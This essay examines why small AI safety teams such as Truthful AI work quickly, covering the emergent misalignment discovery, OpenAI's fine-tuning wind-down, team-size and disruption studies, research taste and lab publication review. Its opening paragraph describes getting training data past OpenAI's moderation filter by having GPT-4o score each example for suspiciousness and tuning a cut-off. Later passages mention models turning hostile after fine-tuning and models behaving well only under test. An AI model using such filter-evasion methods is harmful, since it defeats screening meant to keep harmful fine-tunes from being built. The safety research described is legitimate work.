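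OpenAI's moderation check nearly prevented the discovery. After the first rejection, Betley removed examples that looked suspicious, such as code with a variable named "evil_payload". That was not enough, so he had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each remaining example would look to a layman, from 0 to 100. He then searched for the cut-off that kept as many examples as possible and still got the file through. The team used 6,000 examples, and later found that 2,000 produce only a very weak effect. A slightly stricter check would have left Betley with too small a file, and he would probably have seen nothing. OpenAI has good reason to screen training data, since some customers may want a harmful model. But safety researchers often need the same kind of data, and an automatic check can't easily distinguish the two groups.

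The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but that is a much weaker reason than it used to be to fine-tune through an API, because outsiders can't fine-tune the best closed models. *Self-Modeling Interventions* calls GPT-4.1 the largest frontier model that OpenAI's public service can train, and GPT-4.1 is well over a year older than GPT-6 Astra, the model at the top of OpenAI's price list. The paper still used GPT-4.1, on the grounds that defences against emergent misalignment matter most where companies sell fine-tuning to the public.

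Closed models keep their advantage in experiments where researchers only ask the model questions. At OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens, a thousand 300-token answers from GPT-6 Astra cost $15, or more if the model reasons at length first.

### OpenAI withdraws its service

In May 2026, OpenAI began to close the service that Evans had called underrated. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

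- On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform.
- On 2 July 2026, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will lose the ability to train new models.

Customers can keep using the models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the base model. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini are due to shut down on 23 October 2026. The version of GPT-4o that customers can fine-tune was not on the June 2026 list of planned shutdowns. OpenAI's price list still carried the wind-down notice in September, after GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale.

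The timetable doesn't include a reason for the decision. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), a developer's blog post, presents the argument for it, that models need less adjustment as they become more capable. Its author worries that the labs are also fitting their models to a few favoured uses, which makes them less general and gives customers more reason to want adjustments. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user guessed that the company was short of GPUs and might bring fine-tuning back when it had more. The software company Tessl pointed out that OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as "the tailored option" only a year earlier.

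These complaints came from people who build products. Safety researchers seem to have said little about the change in public, perhaps because the groups that relied most on the service can still use it until January. *Self-Modeling Interventions*, which included GPT-4.1 among its models, came out in June 2026, a month after OpenAI shut out new customers. People starting out lost access first, so a research group that forms in late 2026 can't repeat the GPT-4o experiment from its own account, even if it has the $60.

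New groups can still fine-tune open models cheaply, and they have some protection if a host shuts down. Baseten, another hosting company, offers commands with the same names as Tinker's, and Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows how to send Tinker-style code to a different server by changing the address. Tinker also retired nineteen models on 12 June 2026, including the Qwen3-32B that Redwood Research had used, but Qwen3-32B is open-weight, so anyone who kept a copy can train it elsewhere. Nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of GPT-4o, so outside researchers won't be able to rerun the original emergent misalignment experiment after 6 January 2027 unless the company changes its plans or makes exceptions.

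## Do small teams save time on coordination?

A small team might be quicker than a large one because it spends less time on coordination. Each person who joins a project adds working hours, but is also someone to inform, consult and wait for. Cheap access to models can't explain the difference, because large organisations can rent the same models at the same prices.

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four people form 6 pairs, eight form 28 and thirty form 435. If every pair talks for 15 minutes a week, each person spends 45 minutes a week talking in a group of four, an hour and three quarters in a group of eight, and most of a working day in a group of thirty.

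Organisations reduce the number of links by splitting into teams. If the thirty people form five teams of six, and only the five leads talk across teams, there are 85 links instead of 435. But a question from someone in one team to someone in another then has to go through two leads, and the person asking has to wait for both. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on how much communication is needed, but doesn't account for these delays.

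### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The book is best known for Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He reasoned that the team has to train the newcomers, divide the work again, and maintain more links.

Three researchers with nine person-weeks of work left on a paper due in two weeks will finish in three weeks, a week late. Suppose two people join who need two weeks to learn the project, and one of the three teaches them full-time. In those two weeks, the other two researchers do four person-weeks of work, which leaves five person-weeks for a team of five, or one more week. The paper is still a week late, and any time spent redividing the work makes it later.

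Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. He acknowledged that some jobs, such as picking cotton, divide almost perfectly, while others don't divide at all. The law is also about adding people midway through a project, so it doesn't show that a project that starts with eight people is slower than one that starts with four. For difficult programming, he favoured a "surgical team" of about ten, an idea from his IBM colleague Harlan Mills. One person designs and writes the program, and the rest support that person. This is close to a very small safety team with one lead. Ten people have 45 possible communication links between them, but only nine if everyone deals just with the lead.

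### Lost effort in groups

The psychologist Ivan Steiner wrote more generally in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972) that a group's actual output is its potential output minus "process loss". Some of this loss comes from poor coordination, when people's efforts don't fit together, and some from reduced motivation, when people try less hard because others are there.

The classic numbers come from Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who had men pull on a rope and published the results in 1913. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

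| People | Links | Pull per person, compared with pulling alone | Total loss, in people | Loss per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 93% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 6 | 77% | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 15 | 63% | 2.22 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 28 | 49% | 4.08 | 0.15 |

Eight men pulled about as hard as four would have if none of their effort had been lost. The loss rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of links between people, which makes it look like purely a coordination problem.

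Later experiments showed that groups lose output partly because each person makes less effort, not only because they coordinate poorly. In 1974, Alan Ingham and colleagues blindfolded people and had them pull a rope alone while believing that others were pulling behind them. With two imaginary teammates, they pulled at about 85% of their solo strength, although they had nobody to coordinate with. Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins ran a similar experiment with shouting in 1979. Real groups of six made 36% of the noise that their solo shouts predicted, while people who shouted alone but thought five others were joining in reached 74%. So of the 64 points lost, 26 came from lower effort and 38 from coordination. In a follow-up, the drop in effort disappeared when people believed that the experimenters could measure each person's noise.

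Rope-pulling is a poor model of research because everyone does the same thing at once and nobody contributes an idea the others lack. But the follow-up suggests why people in a very small team might keep up their effort. If two people run all the experiments, each knows if the other hasn't run one. When a draft has six advisers, it is easier for each to assume that someone else has read the appendix.

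Steve Kozlowski, an organisational psychologist who studies scientific teams, told The Conversation that a small, committed group is more likely to reach a breakthrough because a really large one can't coordinate well enough. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, said a small team loses less if a gamble fails because it has less money and fewer careers at stake. These are informed opinions, and neither man gave a measurement of the time lost to coordination.

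### Sixty-five million papers, patents and programs

The most cited evidence in favour of small teams is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to see whether small and large teams make different kinds of contribution. (Evans is the sociologist James Evans, not Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI.)

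Their measure, the disruption index D, looks at who cites a paper later and what else they cite:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. If F is 40, B is 20 and R is 40, D is (40 − 20)/100, or 0.2. A score of 1 means that all the later papers counted cite the paper and none of its references, as if it had replaced them. A score of −1 means that they all cite the paper together with at least one of its references, as one more step in an existing line of work.

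Wu, Wang and Evans had released a preprint in 2017, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, based on a somewhat smaller collection of over 50 million works. It illustrates the disruption measure with two famous physics papers with similar citation counts. Most researchers who cited the paper that introduced "self-organized criticality" didn't cite its references, so it scores as disruptive. Researchers who cited the paper on the first Bose-Einstein condensate made from sodium almost always cited earlier work too, so that paper scores as developing, although it led to a Nobel Prize.

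Disruption fell with each added team member. As teams grew from one to fifty members, the average ranking on D, the measure of disruption, dropped by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. The difference was already clear between one person and ten. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Teams of ten wrote heavily cited papers more often than either, but very few highly disruptive ones. Small teams also built on older and less popular work.

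Small teams might have higher D because inventive scientists prefer them, or because they choose different subjects. To check, Wu and colleagues compared each scientist's papers with one another. Across all scientists, D fell by 0.00027 for each added team member. Among papers by the same scientist, it fell by 0.00018. When they also adjusted for topic, using 100 numbers that a language-processing program had derived from each title and abstract, it fell by 0.00017, which is over 60% of the original effect.

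Those coefficients are tiny. Nine extra colleagues lower a scientist's D by about 0.0016 on a scale from −1 to 1. The percentile figures look large because most papers score close to zero, so a small change in D moves a paper past many others.

Two of the preprint's other findings bear on AI safety. The pattern was inconsistent in engineering and computing, but the data left out conference papers, which are the main form of publication in those fields. Small teams with money from major government funders were also no more disruptive than large ones. The preprint suggests this may be because reviewers are cautious or because teams have to follow the plan in their proposal.

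### The dispute over D

Critics soon noticed that D depends heavily on how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper with a score of 0.2 had listed more references, and another 100 later papers cited one of them without citing the paper itself. R would rise from 40 to 140 and D would fall to 0.1. Some of the 40 papers that cited it but none of its original references would also cite one of the added references. If 15 did, F would fall to 25, B would rise to 35 and D would become −0.05. The paper would then count as developing, though its content hadn't changed.

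This matters because large teams cite more, and because team size and reference lists have both grown over the decades, a trend that critics call citation inflation. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the average reference list grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to about 61 in 2022, and the number of authors per paper roughly tripled by 2024. Even if team size had no effect, D would make the older papers by smaller teams look more disruptive.

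In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) adjusted for references and citations in 7.8 million articles. The effect of team size on the disruption index nearly vanished, and what remained favoured large teams. The difference between articles with 2 and 25 authors was 0.09 standard deviations, which they call noise.

Lin, Li and Wu replied to Petersen's group in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025). Petersen's group had counted only the citations from a paper's first five years. Lin, Li and Wu ran the same model and got the same result for five years, but when they counted citations over ten years or more, small teams scored higher again. They argue that small teams' work takes longer to catch on, so a short citation window misses its effect.

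Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the matter by running all 320 reasonable combinations of the two sides' analytical choices. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 69% of them. They then kept the 60 combinations they considered sound, which compared authors with themselves, adjusted for citations and used windows of at least ten years. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 58 of these, and large teams in none. But the average difference between a team of two and a team of seven was only about 5% of a standard deviation. The gap between a typical author and one in the top tenth for disruption was 30% of a standard deviation, so on these figures who is on a team matters far more than its size.

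The newest study, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), reverses the finding. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty. They also proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the scores. It rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it separates prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than D does.

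The success with prize-winners may be partly due to how often their papers are cited. If a paper has 1,000 citations, 100 of them from papers that also cite a certain reference, and another 200 papers cite only the reference, its score against that reference is (900 − 100)/1,200, or 0.67. If it had only 10 citations, one of them from a paper that also cites the reference, it would score (9 − 1)/210, or 0.04, although the same fraction of the papers citing it left out the reference. Prize-winning papers have many citations, and large teams' papers tend to have more than small teams'. D has the same weakness, so this is no reason to go back to it. Huang and Xie also warn that their result doesn't show that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive. Unlike Leibel and Bornmann, they didn't compare papers by the same scientist, so their large teams may contain different people from their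 small ones.

Missing data causes a separate problem. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked 100 papers listed without references and found that 93 did have them. They were disputing a well-known claim by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk that science has become less disruptive over time, and *Nature* published their criticism in August 2026 with a reply. INSEAD, Park's business school, says that the decline remained large when his team used the critics' own data and model, and that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research but items such as obituaries and book reviews. The dispute is about change over time, but older papers tend to have both smaller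 teams and worse records, so lost references could also raise small teams' scores. Leibel and Bornmann avoided the problem by using only papers with complete reference lists, and still found a small advantage for small teams.

The evidence in either direction is too weak to rely on heavily. The studies that favour small teams find a small effect after the obvious corrections, and the one that favours large teams uses a new measure that is sensitive to citations.

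### A kind of contribution, not a speed

The 2019 result wouldn't show that small teams are fast even if it were beyond dispute. D measures what later authors cite. It doesn't include when a project began, how long the experiments took or how many meetings the team held, so it can't measure time to first result or publication.

The same research found that papers by small teams tend to take longer to be noticed. Wu and colleagues used a "sleeping beauty" index, which is high for papers that go unnoticed for years before a burst of citations. The average for teams of one or two was four times that of teams of ten. Emergent misalignment was taken up unusually quickly, with OpenAI publishing an extension of it within four months.

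That sequence does fit a different explanation of the data. Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested to The Conversation that team size may depend on how developed an idea is. A few people start on something unconventional, and if it passes the first tests, it attracts more money and scientists. Small teams would then look disruptive because new ideas begin with them, not because being small helped them think.

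### Counting the people in a safety team

All these studies count authors, which is a poor guide to how a safety paper gets made. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that the average AI preprint had about 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025. University papers averaged 4.7 by 2025, while the average for company-only papers passed eight in 2024. The emergent misalignment preprint has eight authors, so by this count it looks like the work of a company and is near the top of the one-to-ten range in which Wu, Wang and Evans found that disruption falls as teams grow.

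But an author list doesn't show who does the daily work. Suppose three of eight authors run the experiments and talk constantly with each other and with the lead, while the other four each advise the lead now and then. That makes ten links, only six of them in constant use, instead of the 28 there would be if everyone talked to everyone. Many safety papers have two or three main experimenters and a longer list of advisers, and a company paper with eight authors may have the same small core.

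How much time a small team saves on coordination also depends on the stage of the work. Betley needed only one colleague's suggestion to reach the first hostile answer. Any time small teams save by talking less should therefore come mostly in the months between the first result and the preprint, when several people have to agree on which controls are enough and what the paper should claim.

### What large groups do better

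Extra people can also help most during those months of checking. Each control model for emergent misalignment was a separate job, so one person could have prepared the secure code while another changed the requests and a third ran the ability tests. This work is closer to Brooks's cotton-picking than to a program that only one person understands, provided everyone knows the methods from the start.

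More readers also catch more mistakes. If each reader independently has a 50% chance of spotting a flaw, one reader misses it half the time, and three all miss it one time in eight. The shouting experiments suggest this benefit is limited, because readers may check less carefully when they think others are checking too. A group can reduce that risk by giving each reader a specific part of the work.

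Large organisations also save time by sharing tools. If a program for running and scoring tests takes three weeks to write, a lab with ten projects only has to write it once, while ten separate teams may each write their own. Small teams can avoid some of this work by using what others have built, as Betley did with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The UK's AI Security Institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect.

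A large lab can also divide its staff into small teams. Anthropic's 40 or so safety staff have 780 possible links between them, but they are spread over thirteen teams of about three people each, so a typical member has two close colleagues, as at Truthful AI. If outside teams are still faster than these, team size is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers at the lab would have to be losing the extra time elsewhere in the company, such as in getting agreement from other teams.

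## How much depends on one lead's research taste?

Judging by Leibel and Bornmann's figures, who is on a team matters far more than its size. In a very small team, the lead is the obvious person to look at, because a group of three can't sustain many failed projects. One observer who studied Truthful AI's work in 2026 attributed its influence largely to Evans's research taste and urged others to try to reproduce it.

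### What research taste covers

People often use "taste" to mean a knack for choosing good problems. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who has supervised more than twenty papers on interpretability, gave it a broader meaning in a series of essays in 2025. He uses it for the intuition and judgement behind any research decision that has no obvious right answer. These decisions come up throughout a project:

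- **Choosing a problem:** is it worth solving, and can this team solve it?
- **Exploring:** is an odd result a clue or just noise, and when should the team give up on it?
- **Designing experiments:** which test would come out differently under two competing explanations?
- **Writing up:** which claim does the evidence support, and which parts can the reader do without?

In the emergent misalignment project, following up on a model's low self-rating was an exploration decision, and training a second model on secure code was a design decision.

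Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, where each decision with a known outcome is one training example. Researchers often learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but they may wait months or years to learn whether they chose a good problem. Nanda therefore expects people to get good at designing experiments long before choosing problems. He also warns that people usually become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are good.

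### The arithmetic of a better hit rate

Suppose a team tests each idea with a pilot experiment that takes t weeks, and a fraction p of its pilots succeed. If the pilots run one after another and their outcomes are independent, the average time to a first success is t/p. With three-week pilots, raising the success rate from 10% to 30% cuts the average wait from 30 weeks to 10.

Other changes can save about as much time.

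| How the team works | Average weeks to a first success |
|---|---|
| Three-week pilots, 10% succeed | 30 |
| Three-week pilots, 30% succeed | 10 |
| One-week pilots, 10% succeed | 10 |
| Three-week pilots, 10% succeed, three at a time | 11 |
| Three-week pilots, 10% succeed, failures dropped after a week | 12 |

A large organisation can make up for mediocre taste by running three pilots at once. A very small team may not have the people for that, so it has more to gain from choosing well. The last row also involves taste in Nanda's sense, because someone has to recognise a failing pilot after one week without abandoning the good ones.

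Luck still matters a lot. After ten pilots, or 30 weeks, a team with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of having found nothing, compared with just under 3% for a team with a 30% rate.

Small differences in judgement can lead to a threefold difference in success rates when a project needs several good decisions in a row. A former mentee of Evans gives the example of a four-step proof. Someone who picks the right move at each step 80% of the time completes the proof in 41% of attempts, compared with 13% for someone who picks it 60% of the time.

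All these success rates are invented. Nanda says his own intuitive recommendations have a "decent hit rate" but gives no number. Taste would save a lot of time if leads differed this much, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether they do.

Time to first result is three weeks for both teams in the first two rows. The team with better taste saves time by going through fewer failed ideas, which rarely appear in a publication record.

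### How Evans works

In the 2024 interview with Trazzi that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, Evans said he sets aside time to think alone with pen and paper or a whiteboard, without reading or running experiments. Some of his ideas come from this, and others from conversations with safety researchers outside the project.

He also does a lot of hands-on work. He has been prompting language models since 2020, including for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model gives true answers or repeats common misconceptions. He has also fine-tuned models often enough to have a sense of what usually works. Seeing so many ordinary answers should help a lead notice strange ones.

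Evans looks for concepts that people discuss but can't yet measure. One was situational awareness. Safety researchers worried that a model might recognise a test, behave well during it, and act differently afterwards. To study this, Evans and his co-authors divided the concept into three parts:

1. Does the model know what it is?
2. Does it know its circumstances, such as that it is talking to a user in a web app?
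3. Can it use this knowledge to act?

They then wrote questions whose answers they could check, such as which company created the model. The resulting benchmark had about 17 tasks and 12,000 questions.

One task shows how this differs from collecting anecdotes. In 2024, a widely shared Twitter post described Claude 3 remarking that it might be taking part in a test, after someone had hidden an unrelated passage in a long text. A single remark like that could be luck. Evans's team asked models to describe themselves and their situation at length, using four versions of the prompt and several answers to each. Claude 3 Opus guessed that it was in a research study often enough for Evans to conclude that the guess wasn't a fluke.

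Defining a concept this carefully delays the first experiment, but the team then knows beforehand which answers would count against its idea. That should spare it some inconclusive pilots, though Evans gave no estimate of the time saved.

His background fits the method, since he studied philosophy and ran experiments on human thinking before he worked on language models. But he told Trazzi he would probably have the same mindset without that training.

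### Results that fit in a sentence

The 2026 observer also reported that Evans said in a talk that a good result should be extremely clear, hard to explain in some other way, and not dependent on comparing tiny effects. Ideally, a researcher can state it in one or two sentences with few caveats. This is a second-hand summary, though it matches the kind of work Evans described to Trazzi.

Large effects are quicker to confirm. A common rule of thumb for comparing two rates is that each model needs to give about

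n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

answers, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. If one model misbehaves in 20% of its answers and the other never does, the formula gives about 36 answers from each. If the rates are 2% and 1%, it gives nearly 2,400.

At the fine-tuned GPT-4o price used earlier, the extra answers would cost a little over $20, assuming 2,400 answers of 300 tokens from each of two models. Training is the bigger problem, because two copies of a model can differ by a percentage point even after training on the same data. To show that such a small difference is real, the team would have to repeat the training many times and rule out many other small influences. A lead who drops faint effects early saves the team weeks of this work.

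Emergent misalignment only partly meets the standard. The basic finding fits in one sentence, but the rate of misaligned answers varies so much with the questions and the model that an accurate account needs several caveats.

The standard could also lead a team to ignore something important. If a model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of a thousand, a sample of 36 answers will almost certainly not include any. But if the model answers a million questions a day, it will give dangerous advice about a thousand times a day. Looking for clear effects helps a team find results quickly, but it is a poor way to establish that a model is safe.

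### Is it the lead or the collaborators?

When Trazzi asked Evans how he came up with his ideas, Evans first gave "a ton of credit" to his collaborators. He said Rudolf Laine had led the situational awareness project, and that Johannes Treutlein and Dami Choi had led the work in which models inferred hidden functions.

The insecure-code experiment is also evidence against giving the lead all the credit. It was a side test for another study, and Betley followed up the odd rating. If taste includes knowing which anomalies to pursue, as Nanda says, Betley's taste mattered at least as much as Evans's that month.

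A lead can still influence other people's decisions, through weekly meetings for example. In *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, Chua and John Hughes give advice on presenting results at such meetings and include their own confusing slides as examples of mistakes. Chua works under Evans, and Hughes works under Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic. A junior researcher who has to present a clear result every week will probably start choosing experiments that produce one.

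Truthful AI's list of papers can't show how much of this comes from Evans. He appears on all of them while his co-authors change, as one would expect if his judgement made the difference. But a well-known lead also attracts talented people, who might have done equally good work elsewhere. Separating the two explanations would require seeing how the rest of the team did without him.

### When a leading scientist dies

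In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They then followed the output of 5,267 of the scientists' co-authors, all faculty members at US medical schools.

Scientists' output changes with age and with the growth of their field, so simply comparing the years before and after a death would be misleading. To estimate what would have happened without the death, the economists matched nearly every co-author with a similar scientist who had worked with a star who did not die. They counted each scientist's papers every year, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

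After the star's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the matched group. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5%. The loss became statistically clear only after three or four years, and the co-authors did not recover. When the economists assigned made-up death dates to the stars of the matched group, they found no effect.

To find out what the co-authors had lost, the team compared different groups of them:

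- Those who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost more. Azoulay and colleagues give a figure of 12.2%, which their table suggests is the additional loss, on top of about 6% for everyone else.
- Those who worked at the same institution as the star did not lose more than those elsewhere.
- Those whose star had sat on a committee that awards government grants did not lose more either.
- Those who had only ever appeared alongside the star in the middle of a long author list, where contact is probably slight, had no net loss.

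This pattern suggests that the co-authors lost a source of ideas more than a source of money or contacts. The economists call their case circumstantial, since a star might have helped in ways they couldn't measure, such as influencing journal editors.

The study supports the idea that one person's thinking can raise other people's output, but a loss of 5 to 8% is far smaller than the threefold difference in the pilot example. Most of these co-authors were not close to the star. On average, they had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last more than nine years before the death. Co-authors with ten or more joint papers are a better comparison for members of a small safety team. Their estimated loss is about 10%, but the margin of error is too wide to say that they lost more than the others.

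Most of these co-authors had their own careers and laboratories. A junior researcher whose lead chooses the problem and reviews the results each week might lose much more, but the study excludes trainees, so it doesn't test this.

### What a single lead costs

A lead who must approve every decision will slow the team down. Suppose the lead sees each project once a week, so a question raised at a random moment waits half a week on average. If a three-week pilot runs into three such questions, and work stops each time, it takes four and a half weeks. At a 30% success rate, the average wait for a first success rises from 10 weeks to 15. Waiting for the lead's approval is therefore worthwhile only if the team's success rate would fall below 20% without it. This is a good reason to give each project its own leader, as Evans does.

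People who learn from the same lead may also make the same mistakes. In the pilot example, if ten teams each have a 10% chance of success and pursue unrelated ideas, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds in the first three weeks. If all ten copy one person's judgement and run the same pilot, the chance is 10%. Following the 2026 observer's call for more people to reproduce Evans's record could therefore make each team better and still leave the field with fewer discoveries, if the teams all look in the same places.

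A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, suggests that stars can narrow a field in this way. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. This time the economists followed whole subfields, each made up of articles on topics similar to that of one of the star's recent papers. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with about 31,000 that had not.

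After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the gain from other scientists outweighed the loss. Total output rose by around 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The additional papers came mostly from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's central topics but tended not to build on the star's work, and an unusually large share became highly cited.

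The stars don't seem to have deliberately excluded outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on panels that review government grant applications, and another three had edited journals. More outsiders arrived when the star had been especially accomplished. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge someone so prominent, although this part of their evidence is a correlation.

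They warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure. Life scientists mostly work in small, fairly separate subfields, and a newcomer may need a laboratory and a large grant. In AI safety, someone who disagrees with Evans can test an idea for $60 and post the result, so a prominent lead probably deters fewer people. But the field is small enough for one person's interests to affect what a noticeable share of newcomers work on.

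Evans sometimes asks outsiders to check his group's judgement. The group's paper on the "reversal curse" showed that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Before releasing it, the group asked someone at a leading AI company whether the result would speed up AI development more than it helped safety. Evans told Trazzi that an outsider can reduce the group's biases. A team could also seek outside advice when choosing a project.

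Outside advice does less to reduce the group's dependence on Evans. His collaborators would need another source of ideas if he left. In the first star study, the co-authors were established scientists, but they had not made up their losses years later.

### Can it be taught?

Nanda thinks people learn most of their research taste, though he also gives talent an important role. He advises getting more feedback and learning more from each piece. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, a junior researcher should predict the answer. If the mentor chooses the other experiment, the researcher should ask why and repeat the reasoning back until both agree on it. Nanda also recommends guessing a paper's results before reading them, though he notes that published papers give a biased picture because failed projects are less likely to appear.

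The former mentee of Evans makes a similar case for mentors with a rough calculation. Testing ten ideas with large experiments might take a month each, or about 7,300 hours in total, while an experienced researcher can comment on all ten in an hour, which is roughly 7,000 times faster. A mentor's opinion is less reliable than an experiment, but it can help a beginner avoid testing ideas that are unlikely to work.

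The same former mentee believes that taste takes longer to develop than any other research skill and accounts for most of the gap between junior and senior researchers. Nanda partly agrees. He calls taste one of the hardest skills to learn and tells beginners to expect slow progress in choosing problems. Both think good strategic judgement takes years, but Nanda is more optimistic about how much deliberate practice can speed it up.

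Neither Nanda nor the former mentee has much evidence. Nanda draws on the people he has supervised, who work in interpretability, where he says experiments give unusually quick feedback. He has no comparison group of similar people who learned without him. The former mentee relied on three structured interviews, some informal conversations (including one with Evans) and time working under Evans. The mentee repeats the common claim that great researchers have nearly always had great mentors, but doubts that good statistics on it exist.

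In the first star study, about 8% of the co-authors had trained under the star, and they did not lose more than the others when the star died. They may have already learned what the star could teach them, or the star's judgement may never have mattered much to their work. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they omit former trainees who never became faculty members.

It is hard even to tell who has good taste. Suppose two leads each choose ten projects, and one has a true success rate of 10% and the other 30%. The weaker lead will still have three or more successes 7% of the time, and the stronger lead will have one or none 15% of the time. If each lead runs one six-month project at a time, collecting even this much evidence takes five years.

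Short pilots would give an answer sooner. Nanda advises researchers to write down their predictions, so the lead and the newcomers could each record an estimate of every pilot's chance of success before it starts. At three weeks each, one person could finish about seventeen pilots in a year. After a few years, the team could see whether the lead predicted better than the newcomers, and whether the newcomers were catching up.

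## Does freedom from launches and internal review make outside teams faster?

A safety team inside a frontier lab can be as small as Truthful AI and have a lead with equally good research taste. But its members work for a company that sells AI models, which can slow them down. The company may need them to test a model before launch, and other departments may want to check their papers before anyone outside the company sees them.

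A launch can interrupt a project at any stage. Internal review comes once there is a draft, but a researcher who expects trouble with review may avoid the subject from the start.

### How launches take up research time

Before a lab releases a model, someone has to check it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and safety researchers are well qualified to do this. If a lab team works 48 weeks a year and spends two weeks on each of four launches, it loses a sixth of its time, so a project that needs 12 weeks of work takes about 14.4. The real delay could be longer, because people need time to get back into a half-finished experiment.

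Public evidence on testing before launches comes mostly from unnamed sources. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the matter, said the tests had also become less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

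These stories cover whether OpenAI tests its models well enough and don't include how many research hours launches take up. A team that spends days on a test instead of months may even have more time left for research. But the stories do suggest that the work arrives in a rush, which makes it hard to plan experiments.

A company can also move researchers permanently. When Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024, he said the company was disbanding the team and moving its staff to other teams, Fortune reported. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former DeepMind engineer says that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products for Google. The complaint is about research in general, and Nolan doesn't say whether safety staff had the same experience.

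Launches also affect some outside groups. METR exists to test frontier models, so its workload depends partly on when companies release them. Truthful AI has more freedom because it chooses its own questions and can ignore a new model until it needs the model for an experiment.

### Publication review at Google DeepMind

The most specific report of a delay came in April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the story relied on seven unnamed current and former DeepMind scientists. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies, which confirmed a change but not the details the scientists described.

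If a lab had held the emergent misalignment preprint for six months, it would have come out in August 2025 instead of February. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Emergent misalignment was a weakness in an OpenAI model, so a DeepMind team that found it might have had trouble publishing, though nobody has shown that DeepMind's embargo applies to safety papers of that kind.

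Informal work seems to face fewer obstacles. In a comment on *Announcing*, a forum post introducing a blog for OpenAI's alignment researchers, a reader suggested that DeepMind start something similar, subject to "Google's internal publication restrictions". A member of DeepMind's safety staff replied that they mostly post informal results directly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which many safety researchers read. A lab can therefore have strict rules for papers and still let a safety team share early findings quickly.

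The founder of Zeki Data, which tracks where AI staff move, told Nolan that the tighter publication rules coincided with more people leaving DeepMind. Current and former staff gave other reasons for the recent departures, including rivals' offers of cash and stock. Even if the rules drove some people out, about 60% of the researchers and engineers who left in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI rather than to small non-profits.

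### What people at OpenAI say about review

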